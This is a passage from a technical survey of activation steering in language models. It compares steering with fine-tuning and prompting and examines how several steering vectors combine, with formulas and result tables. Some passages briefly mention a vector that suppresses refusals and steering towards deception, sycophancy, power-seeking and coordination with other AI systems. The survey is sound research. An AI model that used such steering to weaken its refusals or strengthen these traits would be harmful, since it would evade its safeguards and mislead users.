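With SPLIT, a single vector did as well as either change to the weights. DiffMean, also a single vector, scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. For concepts like these, the training objective mattered more than whether the change went into the weights or the bias.

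### How closely activation steering can copy fine-tuning

Mentioning a concept is an easy target. On harder tasks the place where steering acts makes a large difference, and Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out why. Each transformer layer, or block, contains attention followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part that works on each token separately. In most current models the MLP computes

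$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\,g, \qquad g = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ stretch the activation into a longer list $g$, and $W_d$ brings it back to its original length.

Steering before the MLP adds a small change $\Delta h$ to the input, while fine-tuning makes small changes to the three matrices. Steering changes $W_g h$ by $W_g\,\Delta h$, and fine-tuning changes it by $\Delta W_g\,h$. The same goes for $W_u$. To first order, when the changes are small enough that their products don't matter, both methods change the same terms in the formula, so one can roughly imitate the other. The imitation is already imperfect here, because a single $\Delta h$ has to stand in for the changes to both $W_g$ and $W_u$.

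Fine-tuning also changes $W_d$, which adds $\Delta W_d\,g$ to the output. Steering before the MLP has no matching term, because its effect always passes through the old $W_d$. Steering after the MLP can make up for this, but the MLP supplies only part of the block's output. In a small Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was 40–70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer. The rest comes from attention and from the residual stream that entered the block. They therefore steer after the whole block, where all three contributions have been added together.

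Their method is more flexible than a steering vector. At every layer it computes a small low-rank function of the activation and adds the result, so what it adds depends on the token, as with LoRA. They also tested a version that learns one fixed vector per layer. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, on six tasks that include mathematics, science questions and nested list operations.

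| Model | LoRA | Low-rank steering after the block | One fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Steering after the block came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as steering and did worse on the two smallest models but better on Qwen. The fixed vectors used only about 0.003% as many parameters as the model has and lost more accuracy. Over half of their total loss on Qwen came from the nested-list task, where they lost 11.8 points and the low-rank version lost 3.1.

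#### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation holds for small changes, but Adila and colleagues note that it may fail for large ones. Two models with the same accuracy on a test may still compute their answers differently.

Some functions also require combining fine-tuning and steering. A block's output is $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ is what the MLP adds. In the simplest case, where both lie along one line, changing the MLP's output weights can give $x + aF(x)$, which leaves $x$ unchanged. Linear steering after the block can give $b\,(x + F(x))$, which scales both by the same amount. Only the two methods combined can scale $x$ and $F(x)$ independently. Adila and colleagues went on to train weights and activations jointly, which is covered later with the other training methods.

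Another way to test the equivalence is to convert a finished fine-tune into a vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and averages the differences over tokens and prompts. The average keeps only the part of the change that is common to all inputs.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from LoRA instead. They scale the LoRA addition by a strength $s$, measure how fast a layer's activation changes as $s$ rises from zero, and average that rate over many prompts. The error from treating the change as linear grows with $s^2$ and depends on how sharply the activation curves as $s$ increases. Averaging adds further error if the rate differs between prompts.

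They trained LoRA additions for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three models and tested every combination. With the additions at all layers, the models showed a requested style 78.2% of the time, compared with 42.6% for one-layer vectors made from the same additions and 27.4% for Panickssery and colleagues' averaged differences. Bullet points held up best after the conversion, falling from 94.3% to 63.5%, and analogies did worst, falling from 74.2% to 20.2%. The comparison overstates what a fixed vector loses, because the vectors acted at one layer and the LoRA additions at all of them.

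Results from image generators are more favourable to the idea that steering and fine-tuning do the same thing. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, fixed vectors recovered the reward gain from reinforcement learning, and a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage. But the vectors did not reproduce the tuned models exactly, so the same reward can evidently come from somewhat different computations. The vectors closed 88% of the squared gap in outputs between the original model and one tuned towards images that people prefer, and 69% of the gap to a model tuned on a text-recognition reward.

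### What a prompt does to the activations

A prompt adds tokens, and later tokens take in information from them through attention. To see the effect, Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer that a model had written under an instruction, ran the model over it with and without the instruction, and computed the difference in activations at each token.

*Steer Like the LLM* reports that an instruction's effect inside the model was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An instruction to be sycophantic had the most effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have turned either towards flattery or away from it, and little effect in between. An ordinary steering vector is applied just as strongly in the middle of a phrase as at the point where the answer takes a position.

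Their method, PSR, keeps a single direction $z$ per layer but computes the strength from the current activation $h$:

$$h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + c)\,z.$$

The list $w$ and the number $c$ form a gate, a small trained function that sets how strongly the vector acts at each token. The user sets the overall strength $\alpha$. In the version with the best AxBench scores, training adjusts $w$, $c$ and $z$ so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible.

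The next table shows how much the gate helped on the three character traits, with scores out of 100 at the prompt's level of coherence.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
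| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength across tokens improved the score on all three models when steering at a single layer, but it made little difference when steering at every layer, where constant vectors did better on the smallest model. Heyman and Vandeputte found a likely reason. After a constant vector was added, the pattern across tokens in later layers began to resemble the prompt's, so the model seems to shift some of the effect to the right tokens on its own.

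From layer 10 onwards in Llama 3.2 3B, A-PSR reproduced the activations under a sycophancy prompt more closely than a paraphrase of that prompt did. This is the best evidence that a prompt for a broad trait works much like a set of steering vectors with varying strengths.

For several types of formatting instruction, however, training barely reduced the gap between PSR's activations and the prompt's, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the prompt's effect on activations. Training one-layer PSR to make the prompted answer more probable, regardless of the activations, worked much better. On Mistral 7B, it raised the success rate from 22% to 63%, about the same as the prompt's 62%, so steering produced the same behaviour through different internal changes.

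### When one steered token can replace a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when steering can match a prompt exactly. They studied a single attention head, one of several units that carry out attention side by side. For the token the model is working on, a head gives every visible token $j$ a weight $a_j$ and returns the weighted average of their values $v_j$:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

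A token's value is the information it contributes. Its weight depends on how well its key, a second list computed from its activation, matches the current token's query.

A new prompt token $p$ adds one entry to each sum. Now take a token $t$ that is already there. Suppose steering gives it the weight $a_t + a_p$ and the value

$$\frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

Both sums, and therefore the output, are then the same as they would be with the prompt token. If $t$ has a weight of 1 and $p$ has a weight of 3, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter $t$'s original value and three quarters $p$'s.

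This works if steering can adjust the weight separately from the value. There has to be a direction $z$ that leaves the token's value unchanged but alters how well its key matches the current query. In symbols, with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and $h$ for the current activation,

$$W_V z = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (W_Q h)\cdot(W_K z) \neq 0.$$

The condition is easy to meet because a head's value vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than the activations they are computed from, so many directions in the activations don't affect the values.

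The match between prompting and steering covers one attention head in one layer, with everything else held fixed. The query changes when the model moves to another token, and the same steering vector still matches the prompt exactly only if the query changes in certain directions. Otherwise, the error can grow in proportion to the query's distance from the set of matching queries. Longer prompts and more steered tokens shrink that set. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, errors in the model's actual attention tended to grow with the number of tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the equivalence extends to a whole model.

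The result led to prefix steering, which steers only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. In tests on four models of up to 32 billion weights and five tasks, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general abilities. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a final answer in a box, while steering was stronger for safety and for getting a model to leave out the box it habitually uses in mathematics.

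Brief steering could affect the format of an answer that came only after long reasoning. The altered activations or the words the model has already written may carry the effect forward. For instance, a model that has just written "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse without further steering. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Rewriting a prompt as a change to the weights

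A prompt can also become a change to the weights. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from an exact result that several of them had proved earlier. Take one block and one token, and let $a$ be the output of attention (including the incoming stream) without an instruction, and $a + \delta$ the output with it. Let $W$ be the first matrix of the MLP. Without the instruction, the MLP receives $Wa$. Now change the matrix to

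$$W + \frac{W\delta\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying this by $a$ gives $Wa + W\delta$, which is exactly what the MLP would have received with the instruction. Adding $\delta$ to the block's final bias accounts for the part of the stream that bypasses the MLP, so the output is the same without the instruction.

The added matrix has rank one, like the smallest LoRA. But $\delta$ and $a$ differ for every token, so each token needs its own change, and computing that change requires the instruction. To get a reusable change, Mazzawi and colleagues look for one vector and one matrix that fit many tokens as well as possible. The best vector is the average of the differences $\delta$, which is DiffMean applied to the same text with and without an instruction. The best matrix comes from least squares, the method used to fit a line to scattered points.

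They tested this on Gemma 3 1B. With no instruction in the prompt, the altered model added and multiplied lists of numbers as reliably as the original model did with an instruction, and ten examples were enough to compute the change. When rewriting toxic sentences, it reduced toxicity from 91% to 6%, about as much as the instruction did, but kept less of the original meaning. Accuracy dropped from 97% to 93% on French-to-English word translation and from 79% to 48% on naming capital cities. The method could also store a made-up dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but performance fell sharply when the questions used a different template.

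The averaging seems to preserve a rule well when it applies in much the same way to every input. More can be lost when a task needs a different result for each input, which fits the earlier finding that DiffMean works for broad behaviours but fails on exact wording.

### Steered activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that steering and prompting almost never produce identical activations. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. Under standard assumptions about how training starts, the chance that a steered activation exactly matches one of those points is zero. Even if someone chooses a steering vector that produces a match at one token, the steered and prompted activations almost surely differ at the next.

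The proof that steered and prompted activations almost never match exactly is weak evidence that the two methods work differently. It builds on an earlier theorem that two different prompts also almost never produce identical activations, and that theorem doesn't show that "be brief" and "keep it short" work in different ways. A more useful question is how close steered activations can come to prompted ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave open.

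On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, they compared a vector that suppresses refusals with prompts containing up to 64 example exchanges in which the model complied. As the number of examples grew, the model refused less often, as it did under the vector, but its activations moved further from those the vector produced. Long lists of examples and a refusal vector therefore seem to reduce refusals in different ways, at least in one small model. A-PSR came close to its prompt because its developers trained it to, and a vector from another source would not necessarily do the same.

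### What this predicts for combinations

Two controls for the same concept will often push in similar directions. When they do, adding the second should resemble strengthening the first. This helps while preference is still rising, but mostly reduces utility once preference has levelled off. For example, adding a politeness vector to a model already fine-tuned to be very polite should bring little benefit.

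Combining two controls is more useful when each does something the other can't. A prompt can supply exact details, while a steering vector can shift activations by an adjustable amount. Changing an MLP's weights and steering after the block also affect different parts of the same sum. A Bayesian account treats prompting and steering as ways of changing the model's belief in a concept. It makes more specific predictions, which researchers have tested on combinations of the two.

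The first-order analysis also suggests when interference should appear. If two controls have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, their joint effect on a later activation is roughly

$$s_1 u_1 + s_2 u_2 + s_1 s_2\,c,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their separate effects and $c$ is what arises only when both are present. (Each control also has a squared term of its own.) Doubling both strengths doubles the separate effects but quadruples the interaction. Two controls that add up neatly at low strength can therefore still interfere when someone turns both of them up.

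## When can several steering vectors simply be added?

Adding two steering vectors often works when their directions are nearly orthogonal, each is applied at a layer and strength that suits it, and a single answer can easily show both behaviours. Adding three or more vectors at one layer is much less reliable. The angle between two vectors can help flag combinations that may fail, but there is little evidence so far that it predicts which will succeed.

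The simplest method adds every vector to the residual stream at the same layer. If the activation there is $h$ and the vector $v_i$ has strength $\alpha_i$, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i.$$

The other option is to add each vector at its own layer $l_i$:

$$h'_{l_i} = h_{l_i} + \alpha_i v_i.$$

Neither requires training beyond what went into making the vectors. An operator can also remove one vector or change its strength without recomputing the others.

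### What happens when the directions overlap

The cosine of two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product, $c = v_1 \cdot v_2$. Adding $v_1$ to an activation therefore also moves it by $c$ along $v_2$.

Two-number activations show the effect. Let $v_1$ be (1, 0). If $v_2$ is (0, 1), then $c = 0$, and adding $v_1$ moves the activation by 1 along $v_1$ and not at all along $v_2$. If $v_2$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $c = 0.6$, and adding $v_1$ alone already moves the activation by 0.6 along $v_2$. Adding both gives

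$$(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8),$$

which is a shift of 1.6 along each direction. An operator who tuned the two vectors separately now gets 60% more push than intended on both, perhaps enough to damage the answers. With $c = -0.6$ the vectors partly cancel, and each direction gets a shift of only 0.4.

For two vectors, the operator can correct for this by changing the strengths. At $c = 0.6$, strengths of 0.625 give a shift of exactly 1 along each direction. When the vectors nearly oppose each other, the correction requires a much larger total shift in the activation. At $c = -0.9$, both strengths have to be 10, and the activation moves by about 4.5 in total to gain 1 along each direction.

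Steering vectors taken from real models can overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) made vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic ones. The overlap also depended on the layer, and the same pair could be close to orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Vectors also differ in length, and the longest has the most influence in a plain sum. Among the paper's vectors for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 removes that imbalance but not the overlap.

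### Why orthogonal vectors can still interfere

The overlap calculation describes only the layer where the vectors are added. Later layers are non-linear, so the vectors can also interact there, as the first-order analysis suggested. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ from an activation $(x_1, x_2)$ that starts at (0, 0). Adding either of the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone leaves the unit's output at 0, but adding both raises it to 0.5.

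Rescaling inside the model can also cause interference, because it lets one strong steering vector weaken another even when the two don't overlap. Most transformers bring the activation to a standard size before each attention and MLP step. If an activation has length 10 and a vector of length 10 is added at right angles to it, the new length is about 14.1. After rescaling, everything else in the activation, including any other steering vector, is 71% as large as it would have been without the addition.

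Using separate layers doesn't avoid these problems. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, point out that a vector added at layer 11 is added to an activation that steering at layer 10 has already changed. The first vector's effect also stays in the residual stream, and later layers may change its direction. The relevant angle is therefore between the second vector and the first vector's effect at the layer where the second is added.

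### Conflicting results

Van der Weij and colleagues' experiments gave plain addition a poor reputation. The researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat and five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. They derived the vectors from contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues had done. They then merged all five into one vector in eight ways. They summed or averaged the vectors, with or without scaling each by the strength that had worked best for it alone, and either added or subtracted the result.

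Van der Weij and colleagues tried combining steering vectors for five behaviours. Most of the merged vectors had weaker effects than the separate ones, and some shifted behaviour in the wrong direction. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction. Results improved when the researchers added the five vectors separately, one at each of layers 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as they had alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy did not respond, but its vector had hardly worked by itself either.

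This comparison gave separate layers an advantage. Averaging five vectors cuts each one to a fifth of its strength, so some of the merged versions were unlikely to work. The researchers also tested each merged vector at only one setting, but tested the separate vectors at a range of strengths from −2 to 2.

The steering strength may instead need to change as the answer grows. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B towards another language and an informal style at once by adding vectors to every attention head in every layer. Steering only the first token usually failed. Asked in English to name two types of desert biomes, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English: "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering worked better, but at high strengths it produced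 nonsense.

Their solution was to set the strength afresh at each token. The model predicts the next token twice, once without steering ($p$) and once with a vector at strength 2 ($p'$). The strength for that vector is then

$$\alpha = \min\big(\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p'),\; 2\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. Scalena and colleagues compute it over only the most likely tokens. If the answer is already in Italian, the Italian vector barely changes the prediction, so the divergence is small and the vector's strength falls towards zero. In most cases, adjusting the strength this way gave the best balance between fluency and the two target properties. Strong steering was needed mainly on the first few tokens. When the researchers instead put examples with both properties in the prompt, the model's answers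 were in the right language but mostly not informal.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, avoided merging vectors because of the earlier failure. They added two vectors to Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, each at the layer where it had worked best alone. One test combined vectors for output format and length, and another combined vectors for writing in lowercase and leaving out a given word. Both targets improved in each test. This was a side experiment on one model, but the results fit the idea that vectors need separate layers.

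Later work shows that adding vectors at the same layer is not always a problem. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, added vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" at layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B. When they held the first at strength 1 and raised the second from −1 to 2, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The pattern was the same at four neighbouring layers. This test used two vectors instead of five, kept each at full strength, and combined traits that are easy to show in one reply.

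Steering becomes harder with more vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues used simply adding the vectors at one layer as a baseline for their method, which rotates activations. For every combination of one, two or three of their five tones, they counted how many of the requested tones became stronger in each answer.

| Model | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 49% | 35% |
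| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 56% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 47% | 40% |

On the smallest model, the less successful of two tones ended up about where it had started, and the least successful of three lost a full point out of ten. Interference may not account for all of this. Each tone appears equally often at every stage, so the unsteered model's average score should stay the same, but it rose from 3.80 for one tone to 5.06 for two. This suggests that the judge scored more generously when rating two tones together. The higher starting score left less room for improvement. Ghasemi and colleagues also tuned one common strength for each combination, not one for each vector.

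### Choosing each layer and strength separately

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of plain addition at separate layers. They suspected that earlier failures came from poor choices of layer and strength, so they tuned each vector alone, on four models with 8 to 70 billion weights, and then used the vectors together at the same settings.

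Every vector was a difference in means, taken at the last token before the answer and rescaled to length 1. For language, they subtracted the average activation on English sentences from the average on sentences in one of nine other languages, with 260 sentences for each. For conciseness, they used 540 requests with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise". They tried four layers and five strengths for each vector and settled on these:

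| Model | Layers in model | Language: layer, strength | Conciseness: layer, strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 6, 4 | 14, 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 16, 4 | 36, 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 10, 40 | 22, 60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 12, 80 | 28, 80 |

Steering worked best at a layer about a fifth of the way through each model for language, and a little under halfway for conciseness. At the latest layer tested, language steering hardly worked at any strength. The Qwen models needed strengths about ten times as high as the other family did, even though all the vectors had length 1, so settings from one family would not work in the other.

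Kang and colleagues scored the combination on 70 requests per language. The score was the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of answers in the right language, their relevance, and how much shorter they were than the unsteered answers. Shortening an answer from 400 tokens to 100, for example, scores 0.75 on the last measure. The prompt used for comparison only named the language and asked for a brief answer.

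Adding a language vector to a conciseness vector generally scored below prompting on average, and results varied considerably by language. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, while Qwen2.5 14B did best and scored high in most languages. Another pair of attributes, whose vectors were closer to orthogonal, combined more reliably.

One of the examples that Kang and colleagues list as successful still had clear flaws. The steered Llama 3.1 8B was asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. It answered in German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer was short and in the right language, but it had several grammatical errors and did not mention herd immunity.

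These results show that good settings for single vectors can carry over to a combination, though they may not always do so. Kang and colleagues did not retune the strengths after combining the vectors, so plain addition might do better than they found. However, they chose the settings on the same requests they later used to test the combination of language and conciseness, which should have helped steering a little. They also picked the best of three wordings for each part of the prompt.

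### Does the cosine predict success?

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal for addition to work. The language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine similarity in the later layers, and that pair was the less reliable one. Among individual languages, those that lost most when a second vector was added to the language vector tended to have cosines further from zero. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support and note that the relationship is imperfect.

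The comparison between attributes rests on only two pairs, and every cosine was small. Small cosines are expected by default, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. The overlap between language and conciseness appeared in the models' late layers, but Kang and colleagues added the vectors in the first half. They also measured cosines between vectors from the same layer, but combined vectors from different layers.

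Output length may explain part of the pattern. Languages that the model splits into more tokens had a higher cosine with the conciseness vector, and the conciseness score counts tokens. A language that needs many tokens per sentence could therefore have both a higher cosine and a lower score, even if the overlap did not cause the failure.

Other work weakens the claim further. Feng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between their vectors for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless". They maintain that adding vectors still works because the side effects are predictable, but someone who wants an outgoing assistant may not want a careless one. Making the vectors orthogonal doesn't fully solve the problem. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that some interference remained afterward, and in *Activation-Space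 Personality Steering* (2025), forcing all the trait vectors to be orthogonal made steering much weaker.

A proper test would need dozens of vector pairs with a wide range of cosines, measured at the point in the model where the two vectors' effects combine, and a score that doesn't depend on how a language splits into tokens. Until someone runs one, a large cosine is a good reason to adjust the strengths before combining two vectors, but the combination still needs testing when the cosine is small.

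## How can interference between steering vectors be reduced?

The most effective method so far is to let each vector's strength vary from token to token, and to train the gates that set those strengths while all the vectors are active. In the broadest comparison, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, such gates scored 82.5 out of 100 on pairs of a language and a behaviour, compared with 49.6 for constant strengths. However, each combination of vectors needs its own training run, whereas anyone can add ready-made vectors without one. Changing the geometry of the vectors requires far fewer resources than training gates, but the gains have been smaller and less consistent.

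### The price of removing overlap

Suppose two steering vectors of length 1 have cosine $c$, and an operator wants to move an activation by 1 along $v_1$ without moving it along $v_2$. The shortest push that does this is

$$p = \frac{v_1 - c\,v_2}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \lVert p\rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}.$$

For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, $p$ is (1, −0.75). Adding $p$ moves the activation by 1 along the first vector and by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 along the second. The length of $p$ is 1.25, so the activation moves 25% further than under plain addition. At a cosine of 0.87, the length is about 2.03.

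The push also changes direction. Its cosine with $v_1$ is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Removing the part that the two vectors share weakens the steering if the model produces the behaviour mainly through that part.

Raising one trait by 1 while lowering a similar one by 1 requires an even longer push, because reversing one of the vectors makes the pair nearly opposed. If the original vectors have a cosine of 0.87, the push must have a length of about 3.9.

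### Setting a trait's level

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* gives the example of a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm towards patients without agreeing with everything they say. However, the vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions. The paper changes plain vector addition in three ways.

The first change is to calibrate the strengths. The researchers score the model at many strengths and look for an interval from $A$ to $B$ that contains zero, ends near the lowest and highest scores, and rises steeply in between. With $f$ for the score, they minimise

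$$\frac{|f_{\min} - f(A)| + |f_{\max} - f(B)|}{2} + 0.1\left(1 - \frac{f(B) - f(A)}{B - A}\right).$$

They then relabel $A$ as −1 and $B$ as 1. For power-seeking, the interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.5. Stronger steering in either direction had little further effect or made the score fall back.

Next, they set the activation's position along the vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. If $u$ is the vector at length 1 and $t$ is a target point between the average activations without and with the trait, the steered activation is

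$$h' = h + \big(u \cdot (t - h)\big)\,u.$$

Suppose activations average (1, 1) without the trait and (3, 1) with it. At full strength, the method sets the first coordinate to 3, so (1.5, 2) becomes (3, 2) and (2.5, 0) becomes (3, 0). Simply adding the difference between the averages, (2, 0), would give (3.5, 2) and (4.5, 0). With this method, a token that already shows the trait therefore moves less, and one beyond the target moves back.

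When two traits have overlapping steering vectors, setting them one after the other leaves the first off target. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation starts at (0, 0). Setting the position along the first vector to 1 moves the activation to (1, 0), where its position along the second vector is 0.6. Raising that position to 1 moves the activation to (1.24, 0.32), which changes the position along the first vector from 1 to 1.24.

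The third change removes this dependence on order. It describes the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the two vectors as a mixture, $z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2$, and treats $z_1$ and $z_2$ as coordinates. The algorithm separates out the remainder $r$, solves for the two coordinates, changes them, and rebuilds the activation:

$$h' = r + z_1' v_1 + z_2' v_2.$$

Changing $z_1$ doesn't affect $z_2$, so the order no longer matters. Plain addition already has this property, because adding $v_1$ at strength 0.5 raises $z_1$ by 0.5 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. An additive step in these coordinates is the same as plain addition and, unlike the push $p$, still moves the activation by $c$ along $v_2$.

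The map adds a way to measure how much of each vector an activation already contains, accounting for the other vector, and to set both amounts at once. Setting both puts every activation at the same point in the plane spanned by the two vectors, whatever the text, so any differences between tokens within that plane are lost.

#### Results for warmth and sycophancy

The next table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the answer that showed the trait.

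| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by the paper's additive orthogonal method | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The new methods kept 12 to 13 more points of warmth than plain addition at the same level of sycophancy, but the model was still much less warm than without steering. The researchers suggest that the two traits are entangled in ways that a single straight direction can't capture. Their training data also had few examples that were warm without being sycophantic. The map alone doesn't easily explain the 42.0, since an additive step in the map is plain addition. Another difference between the runs, such as step size, must have contributed.

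#### Which change helped most

The researchers also tested ten pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, whose vectors had cosines from 0.62 to 0.87. They held one trait at −1 or 1 and measured how far the other's score moved between its two extremes. The averages were 1.6 and 1.8 for plain addition, 3.2 and 3.0 for setting positions without the map, and 3.2 and 3.5 for setting positions with it. In this multiple-choice test, most of the gain over plain addition came from setting positions.

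The results were different for free writing, where a language model rated answers from 0 to 10 on six pairings. Setting positions without the map hardly changed the ratings, which moved by 0.1 and 0.2 on average. With the map, they moved by 2.2 and 3.3, only modestly more than the 1.9 and 2.8 from plain addition. In the multiple-choice tests on Qwen3 8B, the full method moved the score further than plain addition with the other trait at −1 (0.69 against 0.54), but less with it at 1 (0.38 against 0.62).

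The method takes very little computation, only a few products between each activation and the steering vectors. It is worth trying when two vectors overlap heavily, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it.

### Choosing a new direction for each activation

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replaced the separate vectors with one small neural network, a classifier that takes an activation and gives a score for each attribute. Their method, K-Steering, computes a loss $L$ that falls as the scores for wanted attributes rise and the scores for unwanted ones fall. It then moves the activation one step against the gradient:

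$$h' = h - \alpha\,\nabla_h L.$$

Because the classifier is non-linear, the best direction depends on the activation, including any other attributes already present.

K-Steering's advantage over plain addition shrank as Oozeer and colleagues targeted more attributes. On OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised a second classifier's probability for the target tones by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three, while plain addition raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. The researchers then had a language model judge 15 cases in which the classifier had found the largest differences between the two methods. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 cases, but it preferred plain addition in three of the five cases with three attributes. When the researchers steered at every layer, neither method had a clear lead. K-Steering also requires a backward pass through its classifier at each step, and that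 classifier must be retrained to add an attribute.

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no training. It rotates activations instead of adding to them, which keeps their length the same and so avoids the rescaling problem that a long steering vector causes. For each trait, the method takes the difference in means and the main direction in which individual examples vary around it. It combines these directions into one shared subspace, then follows these steps at each token:

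1. Measure the activation's position $s_k$ along each trait's vector.
2. Give trait $k$ a weight of $\max(0, -s_k)$, so that only traits the activation points away from count.
3. Add up the trait vectors with these weights to get a target direction.
4. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace to face that direction, and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose the trait vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the part inside the subspace is (−3, −4). The weights are 3 and 4, and the rotation gives (3, 4), which still has length 5. ORBIT would have left the token unchanged if both positions had been positive. An optional extra push helps when the part inside the subspace is too small for rotation to have much effect. This push has one strength to tune for each combination.

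Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on conversational tones and on five character traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). The table shows average ratings out of 10 when they asked for three at once.

| Model | Target | Unsteered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
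| Llama 3.1 8B | tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | character traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | character traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | character traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

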